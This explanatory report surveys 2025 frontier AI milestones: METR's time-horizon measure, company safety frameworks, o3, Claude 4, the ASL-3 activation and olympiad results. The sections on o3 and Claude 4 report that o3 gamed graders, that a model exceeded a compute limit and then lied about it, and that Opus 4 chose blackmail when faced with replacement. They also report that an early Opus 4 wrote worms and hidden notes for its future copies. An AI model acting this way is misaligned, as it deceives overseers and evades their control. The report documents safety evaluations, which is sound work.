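# Frontier AI capability milestones of 2025 and what they meant for safety

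## Reasoning models and the measurement of progress, to March 2025

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. During 2025 the companies that build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released models that reason at length before they answer and can complete software tasks with many steps under little supervision. This ability has obvious commercial uses, but it also bears on safety, because a system that can do hours of skilled technical work might help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and might advance AI research faster than people can check it. Several companies had promised stronger safeguards for models that reached stated levels of dangerous ability. Judging how soon models would reach those levels required a measure of progress, and in March 2025 the research nonprofit METR proposed one that shaped the debate for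 the rest of the year.

### From language model to agent

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of writing. For years developers got most of their gains by enlarging this stage. Reasoning models also go through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with known results or programming exercises with tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, writing out its working (a chain of thought) before giving a final answer. A program marks the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make text like that in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write solutions for the model to copy. Over many rounds the working tends to grow longer, and the model checks results and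 backs out of dead ends more often, because these habits raise its score.

OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an account of how it trained its own reasoning model, R1.

Longer working helps because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each fragment of text it produces, so it cannot work through a twenty-step problem in a one-word answer. Written working spreads the steps out and lets the model read its earlier results, notice mistakes and try again. It does not supply facts the model never learned, and its returns diminish. OpenAI's curves for o1 showed accuracy on competition mathematics rising roughly with the logarithm of the computation, so each further gain required a multiple of the computation used for the one before.

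An agent is a model plus a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools. The model reads the task and writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the loop continues until the model submits a result or uses up its budget. Scaffolds differ in quality. METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each new model before running the real test, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

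Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly improve an agent's chance of finishing a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can never recover from an error, finishes a hundred-step task 37% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it finishes 61% of the time. The ability to recover from errors matters at least as much. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reviewed samples of failed runs and found that 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 involved getting stuck repeating an action that did not work, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, though o1 was failing at harder tasks than GPT-4.

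In early 2025 there were good grounds to expect fast gains from reasoning training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributed the more frequent release of better models to reasoning advances that needed less training than the older approach. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, especially on easily verified programming tasks, if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning.

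GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model yet, did worse on mathematics and coding tests than o3-mini, a far cheaper reasoning model. Many people concluded that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. The comparison was weaker evidence for this than it seemed, because GPT-4.5 had not been through reasoning training, and a larger pretrained model might still be a better starting point for that training.

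### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will apply stronger safeguards. By spring 2025, the three leading developers had each set such thresholds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect on 31 March, grades protections by AI Safety Level, or ASL. All of Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2, a baseline that includes training against harmful use and security that can stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 adds a deployment standard, meant to withstand persistent misuse attempts, and a security standard, meant to keep criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model's weights (the parameters that make it work). A model needs both once it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and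 then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model reaches a separate threshold, for AI research, once it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. It then needs ASL-3 security and a written case that the company has dealt with the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals.

Under this policy, Anthropic must show that a model is far enough below a threshold or else treat it as having crossed. The rule mattered within two months, when Anthropic first applied ASL-3.

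The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. In each area, a "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A "Critical" capability creates a qualitatively new kind of threat and requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would be adequate at this level, and committed to halting further development until it had.

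Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), then in force as version 2.0 of February, sets critical capability levels at which a model without extra mitigations could pose severe risk. Its distinctive feature, "early warning evaluations", dates from the first version (Google DeepMind, 2024). These tests are meant to raise an alert while a model is still approaching a level, early enough to prepare a response. A company can therefore report that a model has set off an alert without conceding that it has reached the level. Version 2.0 also covers deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model only appears to share its developers' aims, according to the summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025).

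The schemes use different terms but are similar in substance. OpenAI's High level in biology also concerns a novice with basic training who wants to make a known threat. OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021, which keeps the bar from rising as ordinary chatbots improve. Anthropic's short definition includes no such baseline. A larger weakness of all the schemes is that each company judges its own models. At OpenAI, the leadership can reject the recommendations of an internal advisory group. METR (2025) reviewed several company frameworks that March and found no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk would be.

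Anthropic's policy also sets an earlier checkpoint for its AI research thresholds, which is the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model fell short of that checkpoint, Anthropic would consider the research thresholds ruled out. A measure of AI ability in hours of human work therefore had a direct use in at least one company's safety decisions.

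### METR's time horizon

Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions. Models were saturating benchmarks within a year or two, and a rise from 60% to 80% on one is little guide to what the model could do at work. Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs.

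They assembled 170 tasks from three sources:

- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take a person between one minute and 30 hours. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One that takes about an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another by inferring the rules from examples.
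- RE-Bench supplied 7 machine learning research problems, each set at eight hours.
- The team wrote 66 very short tasks of up to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Without these there would be no way to place models as weak as GPT-2, from 2019, on the same scale.

To measure how long the tasks take humans, METR drew on more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours, mostly by contractors with about five years' experience in a relevant field. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. Successful attempts of 30 and 120 minutes, for example, give a length of 60 minutes, where the ordinary average would be 75. The geometric mean suits data in which one person often takes several times as long as another. METR excluded failed attempts because many contractors gave up for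 reasons that had little to do with difficulty (the pay scheme rewarded moving on quickly). Its researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times. A program scored every run, and METR converted each score to success or failure. For tasks with continuous scores, the threshold for success represented human performance. METR gave less weight to each task in a family of similar tasks, so that near-copies could not dominate the result.

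Last, for each agent METR fitted a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. With base-2 logarithms it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the exponent is zero and the chance is one half.

Suppose a hypothetical agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks. An 80% success rate means that exp(−b × log2(120/24)) equals one quarter, so b is 1.386 divided by 2.322, or about 0.60. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the formula gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + exp(1.19)), or about 23%. A 15-minute task is three halvings shorter, which gives about 86%. The curve is shallow, so the agent still fails some tasks much shorter than its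 horizon and completes some that are much longer.

The first result was that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 to just under an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leader in March 2025. A later revision of the paper puts the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. In January 2026, METR replaced the original task set (TH1) with an enlarged set of 228 tasks (TH1.1). Estimates from the enlarged set are part of the later dispute about whether progress sped up.

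METR had more confidence in the slope of this trend than in any single model's figure, because a task set that was too easy would lengthen every model's horizon but hardly change the rate of growth. The trend is also steep enough that a tenfold error in all the horizons would shift a forecast by only 3.3 doublings, or about two years. If the trend continues, models will reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) around the middle of 2029, or sooner if the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 persists. METR attributed most of the uncertainty in this forecast to whether the trend will hold and whether it applies to real work, rather than to statistical error.

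### Misreadings and objections

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can run. METR notes that when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do every job with an eight-hour day, or any particular share of jobs. In an article replying to critics, published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, since an agent that needs help half as often may fail in ways that take longer to fix.

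The most serious objection is that the tasks are too tidy. They have clear instructions, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, single mistakes rarely ruin the result, and a program scores the work. In response, METR rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". It found that models did worse on messier tasks of a given length, but improved at a similar pace on messier and tidier tasks. This is fair evidence for the trend, but the measured level of ability may be too high for messier work.

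It does not fully answer the objection, because even the messy tasks had automatic scoring, which reasoning training needs. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that METR had measured progress in the domain where reinforcement learning works best. Kwa largely accepts this. Any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so a benchmark that did not overstate the models' abilities at all would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks. He says such a benchmark would be hard to build.

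METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. A critic writing in the AI publication Transformer objected that these other benchmarks prove little by agreeing with METR's, because they share its faults: annotators guessed the task times, and companies tune their models for all of them. METR's own later work gives the objection some support. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November 2026 that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update included tasks that require judgement, one of which was to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

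Critics also objected that the contractors who set the times were unfamiliar with the tasks, whereas most professionals work on material they know. METR measured this gap on a handful of real issues from one of its own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code; one fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times and were lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR therefore interprets the horizon as the work of a new hire or freelancer. The sample is far too small to show that those ratios hold generally, but if they did, a one-hour horizon would correspond to about 3 to 12 minutes of work for someone who knows the material.

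Another objection is that a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. Kwa agrees that some tasks are not worth automating below about 98% reliability. Horizons at 80% were four to six times shorter than at 50%, but they had doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days. METR expects the pattern to hold at higher levels but cannot check, because measuring a 99% horizon would take roughly 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, with almost no faulty ones, and the original study had only 170 tasks in total.

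### The re-analyses of 2026

As models approached the limit of what the task set could measure, the estimates depended more on statistical choices. Alexander Barry, writing for METR in March 2026, tried other reasonable curves and found that they lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. He still thought the choice of tasks was a bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

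In October 2026, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian questioned the formula's assumption that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), they estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models instead of assuming its shape. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart. The leading models had passed the flat stretch by March 2025, so the finding mainly reduces the significance of gains made in the two years before. For the strongest models, the new and old curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute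 the exponential growth, but they see no reason why tasks longer than those in the present set should follow the same relationship between human time and difficulty.

A month later, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, tested how uncertainty in the human timings affects the results. METR's method treats each task's length as exact, although it may rest on one or two people's attempts or on an estimate. Counting the failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Barry's earlier attempt to correct for noisy timings had suggested horizons perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models. This disagreement is a good reason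 not to rely on any one model's figure.

The trend itself could still be biased if stronger contractors took on the harder tasks, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are relative to easy ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. Kwa reports a related worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longest tasks have no human timing, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort how much progress appeared to accelerate in 2025. Even if the measurements are accurate, they do not determine the future trend. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves that matched the data about equally well but differed greatly in their predictions.

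## Gemini 2.5, o3 and Claude 4, March to June 2025

Within ten weeks of METR's paper, the three leading developers had each released a new flagship model. Google released its model first, and people argued more about the missing safety report than about what the model could do.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, in late March 2025 under the label "experimental". According to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, it combined a stronger base model with better post-training, though Google gave no details. It ranked first on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, with a rating of 1437 against 1406 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. That 31-point gap means voters would prefer Gemini's answer to GPT-4o's about 54% of the time. The model also wrote better code than Gemini 2.0 Pro and did well on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from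 public software projects. Google ran that test with a custom scaffold it did not describe, so the score is hard to compare with other companies' scores.

Google released the model without a model card, its name for a system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests). On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) described the relevant promises in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, including tests for dangerous capabilities where it could responsibly disclose them. It made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that Google's announcement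 never mentioned safety. Google DeepMind first responded on 2 April, saying that it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming".

Google published its six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, three weeks after the launch. In it, the company said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after general release, and would report separately on dangerous capabilities. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, he suggested that either Google had not finished its safety tests or it now withheld results until a model reached all users. Google called the charge that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

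A longer report followed in late June, but 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing the company of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. In April it had not answered when Fortune asked whether government institutes had tested the model.

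Google's defence depends largely on calling the model experimental. As Gülen (2025) explained in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, the company publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. But the public could already use this one, and Google was offering it widely to American students. The chance of misuse depends on who has access, whatever the company calls the release. The assurance about testing also doesn't address the complaint, because the pledges were to publish results as well as obtain them. OpenAI also published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and it published none for GPT-4.1 because it said this was not a frontier model.

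### o3 and tools inside the chain of thought

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, together with a smaller model, o4-mini. o3's predecessor, o1, reasoned from the prompt and what it had learned in training. o3 can also search the web, run a Python program or crop an image partway through its chain of thought, and use the result as it continues reasoning. It no longer has to recall every fact from memory or do long calculations in prose. TheZvi's *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who told people to ignore the benchmarks because tool use was the biggest feature. His examples included debugging code by looking up the documentation.

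The same ability makes safety tests harder to interpret, because a model that finds the answer online can score well without having the skill being tested. Where this mattered, OpenAI plotted only results without browsing.

In its system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that both models were below the High threshold in all three tracked categories (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), though they came closest in biology. On questions about the practical know-how that is an obstacle to making a biological threat, o3 beat the 63% scored by a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but not the 80% that experts reached by consensus. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known threats and expected them to reach the High threshold soon. It first applied the High classification that July. In cybersecurity, o3 solved 59% of professional-level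 hacking exercises within 12 attempts each. It could not complete either of two simulated network attacks until OpenAI supplied part of the solution code.

o3's better reasoning did not make it more reliable about facts. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public information on people, it gave false answers 33% of the time, against 16% for o1, though it also gave more correct answers (59% against 47%). OpenAI said this was partly because o3 makes more claims overall. The figures fit that explanation, since correct and false answers add up to 92% for o3 but only 63% for o1. If the models gave no definite answer to the remaining questions, then 36% of o3's definite answers were wrong, compared with 25% of o1's, so answering more often cannot fully explain the increase in false answers. OpenAI said the cause needed more research.

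On its original task set (TH1), METR estimated o3's 50% time horizon at 94 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released seven weeks earlier, had a horizon of 56 minutes. A doubling time of seven months would have raised that to about 66 minutes by o3's release. The interval for o3 was wide, from 48 to 165 minutes, but some people already saw a faster trend.

In a forum discussion, *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, one participant asked whether the gain came from o3's larger budget of 16 million tokens (fragments of text) per task, compared with 2 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A METR employee replied that the team had set the lower limit high enough that it should not matter and mostly did not expect a higher one to help, though that choice might by then be out of date. Another participant guessed that time horizons would double every three or four months on well-defined tasks, but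 still every seven months on realistic work.

### Reward hacking

METR also caught o3 reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. METR had the impression that o3 did this substantially more often than earlier models. In one case, METR asked for a fast program to run a calculation on a graphics chip. The scoring software had already worked out the correct result to check against. o3 wrote code that searched the running program for that result and returned it without calculating anything. The code also disabled a step needed to measure the time properly. As a result, the program appeared to be correct and almost infinitely fast.

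How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that it cheated in 0.7% of runs on the HCAST software tasks and about 30% on the RE-Bench machine learning problems, including every run on one of those problems. METR suspected this was mainly because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to get round and perhaps suggested the idea. The RE-Bench problems were also harder, and the scaffold was different. The overall rate was about 1% of attempts according to OpenAI's summary and 1–2% according to The Decoder.

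These counts are probably too low. METR looked for implausibly high scores on RE-Bench and used another AI model to flag suspicious HCAST runs, then checked the flagged runs by hand. When it tried both methods on the same set of runs by an older Claude model, both caught two cases of cheating, but the search for high scores missed two others and the AI monitor missed one.

Misunderstanding the task explains little of this. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it maintained that its approach was legitimate. Telling it not to cheat had almost no effect on one task METR examined closely, and it planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with real consequences. METR concedes that the model could probably tell this was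 contrived. A one-week project published by BlueDot Impact found cheating in 10 of 10 runs on a similar set-up, and in 3 of 10 after adding a line that threatened disqualification. The project had few runs and used another language model as the judge, so the result mainly suggests that the behaviour is sensitive to wording.

Benchmark scores from automatic graders need a human check. METR counts the successful reward hacks it detects as failures, so they do not inflate o3's 94-minute time horizon. The hacks it missed, at under 1% of HCAST runs, probably do not inflate it much either. On the RE-Bench problem that o3 always cheated on, an unchecked score would not measure its skill at machine learning.

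METR thinks reward hacking arose because cheating earned reward during reinforcement learning. It considers the cases it saw fairly harmless, since o3 described its tricks openly and the resulting programs failed in obvious ways. But trying to remove the behaviour by penalising every hack that a monitor catches could cause problems, because this also rewards the hacks that the monitor misses and might teach a model to leave the plan out of its chain of thought. METR prefers fixing the scoring that models exploit. It also expects reward hacking to hamper automated alignment research more than automated capability research, where progress is easier to measure objectively.

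At this point, o3's chain of thought was still useful evidence of cheating. OpenAI ran a METR classifier over the hidden reasoning behind 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and sent METR the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones. The flagged reasoning discussed the cheating in terse and often broken English.

Other tests also showed outright deception. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for scheming, gave one of OpenAI's two new models 100 credits of computing time for a job that needed more and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500, then told a simulated administrator who asked about it that it had stayed within the original allowance. Apollo still scored both models lower than o1 for scheming overall and thought they were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by scheming.

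### Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May. Like o3, both could use tools while reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reported scores on SWE-bench Verified of 72.5% for Opus 4 and 72.7% for Sonnet 4, ahead of competitors' models. Opus 4 also led on Terminal-bench, a test of command-line work, with 43.2%. Anthropic said both models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to take shortcuts on tasks prone to them.

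The coding lead did not carry over to METR's measure, where o3 kept the highest estimate.

| Model | 50% horizon, TH1 (minutes) | Interval | Later estimate, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 28–94 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 48–165 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 44–144 | 101 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75 | 38–132 | none |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the three newer models from METR's data. Anthropic publicised a job at the Japanese company Rakuten in which Opus 4 reworked software unaided for seven hours. This is compatible with a horizon of 86 minutes, because the seven hours measure how long the model ran on one successful job, not how long a person would need.

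### The first activation of ASL-3

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stronger set of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no earlier model had needed. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives the evidence for these decisions, most importantly a trial of whether the models help people plan to acquire a biological weapon.

Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Dividing each Claude group's score by the control group's gives an "uplift" of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep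 the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic still judged the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3, which seems right given the size of the groups. The control score had a margin of 13 points either way. The uplift would be above 5 at the bottom of that range and about 1.7 at the top.

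Other tests had mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as a sign of ASL-3 ability, and 0.72 on the other, in a range where Anthropic wanted more evidence. Deloitte's biosecurity staff probed the model for three days and noted substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the threshold of 27 and one fewer than its predecessor.

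Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, which was enough under its policy. It never determined that the model had done so. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that Anthropic had planned the step after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly to practise before the protections became essential, and that evaluations take longer as a model nears the threshold. Anthropic reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

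The deployment measures target universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a system's defences and could provide help throughout a long weapons project. They do not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. Separate language models called Constitutional Classifiers check Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful material, initially only on biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless requests. It also uses slower monitoring to look for what the classifiers miss, and pays outsiders bug bounties for finding universal jailbreaks. When a universal jailbreak is found, Anthropic generates many variations on it and retrains the classifiers, aiming to finish within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need can get exemptions.

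The security measures protect the model's weights, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any classifiers. They include more than 100 controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and company machines may run only approved software. The least conventional control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Weights are very large files, so a slow connection gives the company time to notice a theft. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte would take more than 11 days to transfer. Anthropic called the transfer limits preliminary and said that its defences against sophisticated insiders still needed work.

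On the day of the launch, the journalist Lovely (2025) accused Anthropic, in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, of dropping an earlier promise. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic had committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including tests that would warn when a model was getting close to ASL-4. The version in force in May 2025 had no such tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work, that the policy in force stated capability thresholds for ASL-4, and that its board must approve changes. A document linked from Anthropic's website discussed the removal of the promise, but the main list of changes did not mention it.

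The reply shows that Anthropic followed its own procedure, but the later commitment is still weaker than the one it replaced. The difference mattered in practice because Anthropic had to rule out the need for ASL-4 before releasing Opus 4, and its system card described its work on ASL-4 biological and other weapons threats as preliminary. A reader of Lovely's article asked whether the company had technically broken the promise, since it had applied ASL-3 only as a precaution. Another reader objected that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements about a week before the launch, which Lovely considered the more significant retreat.

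### The blackmail test

Anthropic published a broad alignment assessment for the first time with Opus 4, and one test in it drew wide attention. The model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge was having an extramarital affair. Its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. When the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Opus 4's values, Opus 4 still threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models also resorted to blackmail, but less often.

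Anthropic designed the scenario to elicit blackmail and said so openly in the system card. It gave the model the compromising secret, prompted it to think about its goals and left it only two choices, blackmail or acceptance. Opus 4 strongly preferred milder means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the designers had to rule those out. Anthropic explained that such scenarios are nearly always fictional because they are meant to give a model the chance to do something nobody wants it to do. It reported that extreme actions were rare and hard to elicit outside such set-ups, though more common than in earlier models, and that Opus 4 almost always described them openly. Fortune (2025) considered the scenario contrived but said it showed that the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning.

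The 84% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Opus 4 would blackmail a real user. The comparison with earlier models is more informative because they faced the same kind of scenario. That comparison is still open to doubt, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a scenario as a test than when it treats it as real. Anthropic named this as a major risk in its assessments and had seen Opus 4 write in its reasoning that it was probably undergoing safety testing.

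Apollo Research gave a stronger warning after testing an early version of Opus 4, advising Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived more than any other model it had studied. In some runs, the model tried to write self-propagating worms or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Anthropic attributed most of this behavior to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, which it then reduced, partly by restoring training data it had left out by accident. Apollo had also typically told the model to pursue a goal at any cost. Apollo did not repeat its tests on the final model. Anthropic believes the released version behaves much like other deployed models, based on its own tests of similar scenarios.

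## Olympiad gold, gpt-oss and GPT-5, July and August 2025

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5, and several prominent commentators took the model as a sign that AI progress was levelling off.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Contestants write full proofs, and experts mark each one out of seven. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave the 2025 problems to a reasoning model under the same time limits, with no internet access or other tools, and the models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42. *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all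 mean?* (Marcus, 2025, with Ernest Davis) reports that this was the lowest score that earned a gold medal and that 26 of the 630 human contestants scored higher. Only six contestants fully solved the sixth problem.

Google DeepMind took part officially. The Olympiad's coordinators marked its answers by the same criteria as the students', and the company announced the result on 21 July. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI did not enter. OpenAI had three former medallists agree on a mark for each proof, according to the announcement reproduced in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025). It published its score two days before Google. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the organisers had asked companies to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition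 they deserved. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that a board member had asked the company only to wait until the award ceremony ended, which it did.

The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any AI result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest. His objection applies most strongly to OpenAI, since no outsider can check how it ran its test. Google's answers were officially marked, but Luong and Lockhart (2025) acknowledge in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the Olympiad confirmed only that the answers were correct and complete, and did not check the model or the process that produced them. OpenAI also published its proofs, so anyone could check whether they were correct.

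The result was a clear advance on 2024, when Google DeepMind earned a silver-medal score of 28 points with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check each step, and the systems took up to three days. In 2025 Gemini Deep Think read the original problems and finished within the time limit. It explored several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. Google had also trained it further on proofs and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about Olympiad problems. OpenAI said it had not built its model for the Olympiad, and that new general techniques had made the model better at tasks whose results are hard to verify.

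Reasoning training had worked best where a program could mark the answer, and no program can reliably mark a proof written in ordinary language. If OpenAI's account is right, the olympiad results were some evidence that the method could extend to work outside mathematics that needs expert judgement, although neither company published enough detail to show how far.

Two forecasts from early 2022 suggest how surprising the result was. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025 below 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, put it above 16%. In Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, they agreed that a gold would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, because he had given it twice the probability. No gold would have earned Christiano only about an eighth of a bit, since 92%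 is not much more than 84%. Christiano expected gold to depend partly on a lucky mix of problems. He was more confident about the hardest problem, giving AI less than a 4% chance of solving it, and both models failed it in 2025.

The mix of problems was lucky. *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025), a forecast that the research group Epoch AI published before the contest, gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either solve problem 3 or 6, normally the hardest of each day, or find a creative proof. Both models solved problem 3, but it turned out to be unusually easy. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before, and in May an earlier version of Deep Think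 had solved one rated 30. The contest could therefore reveal almost no new ability short of a huge leap.

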